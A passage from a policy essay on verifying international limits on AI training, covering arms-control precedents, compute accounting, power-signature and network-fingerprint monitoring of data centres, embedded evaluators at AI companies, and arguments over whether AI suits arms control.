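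A donor would also find it hard to make its help conditional on access. If the United States knew how to prevent a disaster that could spread across borders, it would want China to use the method whether or not China admitted inspectors. The United States faced the same problem with Russian warheads.

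## Whether AI facilities could be opened without exposing their secrets

Even a government offering useful aid would have to persuade the other country to admit its staff. A visitor who can confirm what an AI facility is doing may also learn how to copy its models or attack the facility. Russian officials had a similar worry about Americans at their warhead plants, and political scientists have found the same problem throughout the history of arms control.

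### Why checking an agreement can be dangerous

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rival states rarely agree not to build a weapon because inspections reveal more than compliance. Such an agreement could save both states money, and each could prove its compliance by letting the other inspect. But an inspector who confirms that a base has no banned missiles also learns how the base is laid out and guarded.

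In their model, one state might arm in secret while the other monitors it. They measure openness as the chance that the monitors would detect cheating, and it has to meet two requirements:

- Transparency: the chance must be high enough to make secret arming a bad bet.
- Security: the monitors must not learn so much that their government would gain more by attacking or arming than by keeping the agreement.

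Suppose cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 70 per cent, but any inspection with more than a 50 per cent chance of detecting it would reveal too many secrets. No level of inspection meets both requirements, so the arming continues. An agreement is possible only if someone finds a way to detect more cheating while revealing less.

Weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s risked exposing secrets about Saddam Hussein's security. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had concealed the weapons also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington could also have helped people plotting against him.

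The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had a better outcome. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept them at its own sites. The negotiators settled for less access. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing details of permitted ones.

On this theory, the danger depends on what other secrets are "colocated" with what the inspectors want to check. That fits the record of the Russian navy, which opened its fuel stores but kept most of its warhead sites closed. But Coe and Vaynman were studying agreements between rivals, not aid, and a state that also gets equipment and wages might accept somewhat more exposure.

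### Daley's extension to AI

In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, applies the trade-off to AI. He imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare any training run above a certain size and let monitors follow it. He assumes that each wants early warning of what the other is doing. A country that expected its lead to bring lasting dominance would have little reason to join.

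A large training run is fairly visible because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of power and cooling. But the same chips may also run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A monitor checking the size of a run might learn how quickly the country could assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks were, which sites did national security work and how a leading laboratory organised its training.

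Better monitoring technology does not necessarily help, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) argued about arms control in general. Daley notes that even a series of bare compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI.

He expects these problems to make each other worse. A country that fears spying provides less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which increases the fear of spying. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from seismologists. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

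Daley mainly proposes what he calls filterability, which means that overseers should be able to separate the proof of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. He cites research that reduced leaks in six narrow tasks, but says it remains conjecture that anyone could do this for advanced AI computing against a hostile state. The cycle he describes is plausible but not inevitable, since the missile negotiators of the 1980s escaped a similar one by asking to see less.

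### Checking that a data centre ran no large training

Suppose two countries have banned training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes this limit for an agreement led by the United States and China. The limit is strict. By the paper's estimate, training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations.

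*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes compute accounting, a method an overseer could use to confirm that a data centre with, say, 10,000 chips has stayed within its limit. The operator records everything the chips have done, the overseer verifies the record, and together they work out whether enough chip time is unaccounted for to allow a banned run. Plutonium plants similarly compare their stock with their books.

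If each chip averages 400 trillion operations a second during training, the banned run would need:

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ chip-seconds, or about 694,000 chip-hours

The data centre has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so the operator would have to account for more than 90 per cent of them to rule out a banned run that month. An operator who spread the run over a year would use less than 1 per cent of the capacity. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, a banned run would occupy every chip for more than nine months, and rough accounts would be enough to rule it out. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because cheating would make less difference.

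The overseer might ask for five things, each of which reveals something else as well.

| Request | What it helps to show | What else it could reveal | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count | The most computing the site could do | National computing capacity and shortages | Photographs of numbered seals, with occasional spot checks |
| Power readings | Whether a large training run is under way | Busy periods, breakdowns and the pace of experiments | A sealed device that reports only yes or no |
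| Network traffic | Whether the data matches the declared work | Models, customers' data and training methods | Coded fingerprints of the data |
| Workload records | What the chips computed | The laboratory's methods and plans | Re-running a sample, with a pass or fail result |
| A tour of the building | Whether there are undeclared chips or cables | The layout, the guards and weak points | Video, for some of it |

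The last column leaves out certificates because they would be less reliable than they were in Russia. A Russian official who signed for a new alarm usually wanted to stop thieves as much as the Americans did, but the person signing at a data centre might be running the banned training.

Power readings come closest to the yes-or-no devices that American and Russian scientists built for plutonium. When thousands of chips train one model, they calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Answering users' questions does not produce this rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham designed a program to find the rhythm in readings from a meter outside the operator's control (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026). In simulations, the program detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes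 of readings, with a 1 per cent false alarm rate.

At that rate, an innocent site would still produce about three false alarms a day, so an overseer would need to combine many readings. Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The most effective, varying the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute periods. Over a whole day, the program still caught at least 87 per cent of these runs, with a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to train a model equally well.

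These results are encouraging, but the power data came from a model of a data centre rather than a real one. Other work with a similar rhythm could also set off the alarm. The rhythm shows that training is taking place but not how large the run is, so the overseer would still need the chip count.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes monitoring network traffic by putting a device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. The device would turn the traffic into hashes, short codes that identify data without revealing it, and send only the hashes to the overseer, while the operator kept the data. Later the overseer would pick some hashes at random, and the operator would send the matching data to a secure facility for checking.

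Random checks can catch an operator who falsifies only a small share of records. If a share *p* of the records is false, the chance that *k* checks will find at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. When one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96 per cent chance of finding one.

The design also addresses the suspicion of tampering that arose with the plutonium devices. A splitter in the optical cable would let the operator read everything that went to the overseer, so the two would not have to trust the same processor. But Cankaya and colleagues have only specified the device, not built it. It would make the results of a banned run hard to send out, but would not stop the run itself. Someone would also still have to enter the building to watch for other cables.

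Re-running a sample of the declared work may not reproduce the original results exactly, because AI chips can give slightly different results for the same calculation. A cheating operator could blame a mismatch on these differences or hide messages in them. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a way to reproduce a deployed model's output exactly, so that each check either passes or fails. The checks would run in a separate data centre that both countries trusted. Both could inspect it before any secret data arrived, as Americans inspected the new plutonium store at Mayak while it was empty.

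Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six verification methods that would work largely independently, so no single one would have to be sufficient. The methods are security features inside the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, protection for whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. They found plausible answers to every obstacle they identified, but much of the equipment does not exist yet or has never been tested against a determined cheat. They were also considering projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A run of 10²⁴ operations would need only 1,000 chips for about a month, which could fall within the sensors' margin of error.

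### Plutonium, chips and model weights

The Russian methods suit AI chips better than model weights, as a comparison with plutonium makes clear.

| | Plutonium | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a thief copy it? | No | No | Yes, almost for free |
| Would an inventory reveal a theft? | Yes, if the measurements are good | Yes | No, because the original is still there |
| Can detectors find it at a border? | Often | No | No |
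| What does it do besides military work? | Fuels some reactors | Runs most kinds of AI | Whatever the model can do |
| What does a thief gain? | Material that still has to become a weapon | Computing power | A working model |

Seals and inventories can't reveal the theft of an AI model's weights, because someone can copy the weights without breaking a seal or removing anything. Security staff have to monitor the data leaving the computers instead, as the American rules for foreign data centres required.

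Secrets stored as data are also more dangerous to lose. An American who learned the mass of a Russian warhead component still had no warhead, but anyone with a copy of a model's weights can use the model immediately. So although touring a data centre should reveal less than touring a warhead plant did, letting a foreigner see the data would be much riskier.

Several of the old methods still work for chips. An overseer can count them, number them and photograph the seals. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chips give off no radiation, so they are harder to trace once they leave a declared site. A photograph of a sealed rack also does not show what the chips are calculating.

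How much a facility must reveal depends largely on why the foreigners are there. A donor helping to protect model weights from theft does not need to know anything about the model. Its engineers could install the equipment on empty machines and leave before the operator loaded the weights, although they would still know how the defences worked. An inspector looking for banned training has to find out what the computers are doing, which is much closer to what the operator wants to keep secret.

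Some AI research would escape all these checks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI with much of a physical presence, and that research needs relatively few chips. Inspecting a data centre would not reveal a better training method that a scientist had worked out on a small computer elsewhere. Such a method could also make the agreed limit obsolete, because a training run within the limit would then produce a more capable model.

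### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two leading American companies have already given outsiders access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

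OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Neither company gave evaluators access in return for foreign aid, and in some ways the evaluators have better access than American auditors had in Russia. So AI companies can let outsiders see sensitive work when they want to.

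But these arrangements protect secrets mainly by trusting visitors to keep them, and Daley says that trusting the inspector "is not a security architecture". A company can choose evaluators it trusts, agree on what they may see and end the arrangement if they leak. It would have much less control over an inspector from a rival country, whose government might want the secrets more than the inspection.

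Evaluators might still serve as go-betweens for foreign governments. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect everything and report only whether a state was complying. Both states would have to believe that the third party was impartial and free of spies, which would be hard to guarantee after the CIA used the inspections in Iraq to spy. Beijing would probably not trust evaluators picked by American companies, but it might accept a jointly chosen group that used similar methods.

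### Whether AI is suited to arms control at all

Some specialists think no arrangement of inspectors and devices would be good enough. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves by how easily an outsider could tell military from civilian uses and how widely each technology had spread through the armed forces and the economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely, which reveals too much when the technology is widespread.

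A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but an inspector there learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe expect civilian and military AI to be similarly hard to tell apart, but they also expect inspections of AI to expose other military secrets. This puts AI in what they call the "dead zone", along with cyber weapons and most space technology. Almost no technology in that zone has come under an arms control agreement. They suggest agreeing on how states behave instead, although a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

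Dodge and Hochberg (2026) go further in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, arguing that chip time, weights and engineering talent are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". The same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with no change that an inspector could find. They also argue that China would cheat while American law made the United States comply, and they would rather use export controls to keep chips and other essentials from China. They say that Claude 4.7 wrote most of the section containing the inspection argument, from a conversation with one of them.

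The legal brief example is a good objection to banning particular uses of AI, but a weaker one to limiting the size of training runs. A size limit would apply whatever the model was for, so an overseer would not have to tell a military run from a civilian one. An overseer could also measure chip time, at least in declared data centres. Export controls depend on knowing where chips go and who uses them, and an overseer would need much of the same information. Dodge and Hochberg themselves describe how leaky the present controls are.

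Vaynman and Volpe's other concern, that inspectors would learn too much, would remain even with a size limit. In the talks on the Chemical Weapons Convention, chemical companies feared for their trade secrets and pressed for limits on inspections, but the treaty still provided for inspections. For the treaty banning biological weapons, however, the United States rejected a proposed system of checks, partly to protect proprietary information, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). Yes or no devices might bring AI closer to the chemical case, if engineers can show that the devices work in a real data centre even when the operator tries to cheat.

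Supporters of verification accept that this will take work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes Baker's view that, with preparation, the difficulties could be "reduced to levels that were successfully managed in nuclear arms control". That seems too hopeful for a limit as low as 10²⁴ operations, but more reasonable for one so high that a violation would occupy a large data centre for months. Undeclared data centres would remain a problem at any limit, because overseers can't install meters or seals in a building they don't know about. Finding one would probably depend on spies, satellite pictures and employees willing to talk.
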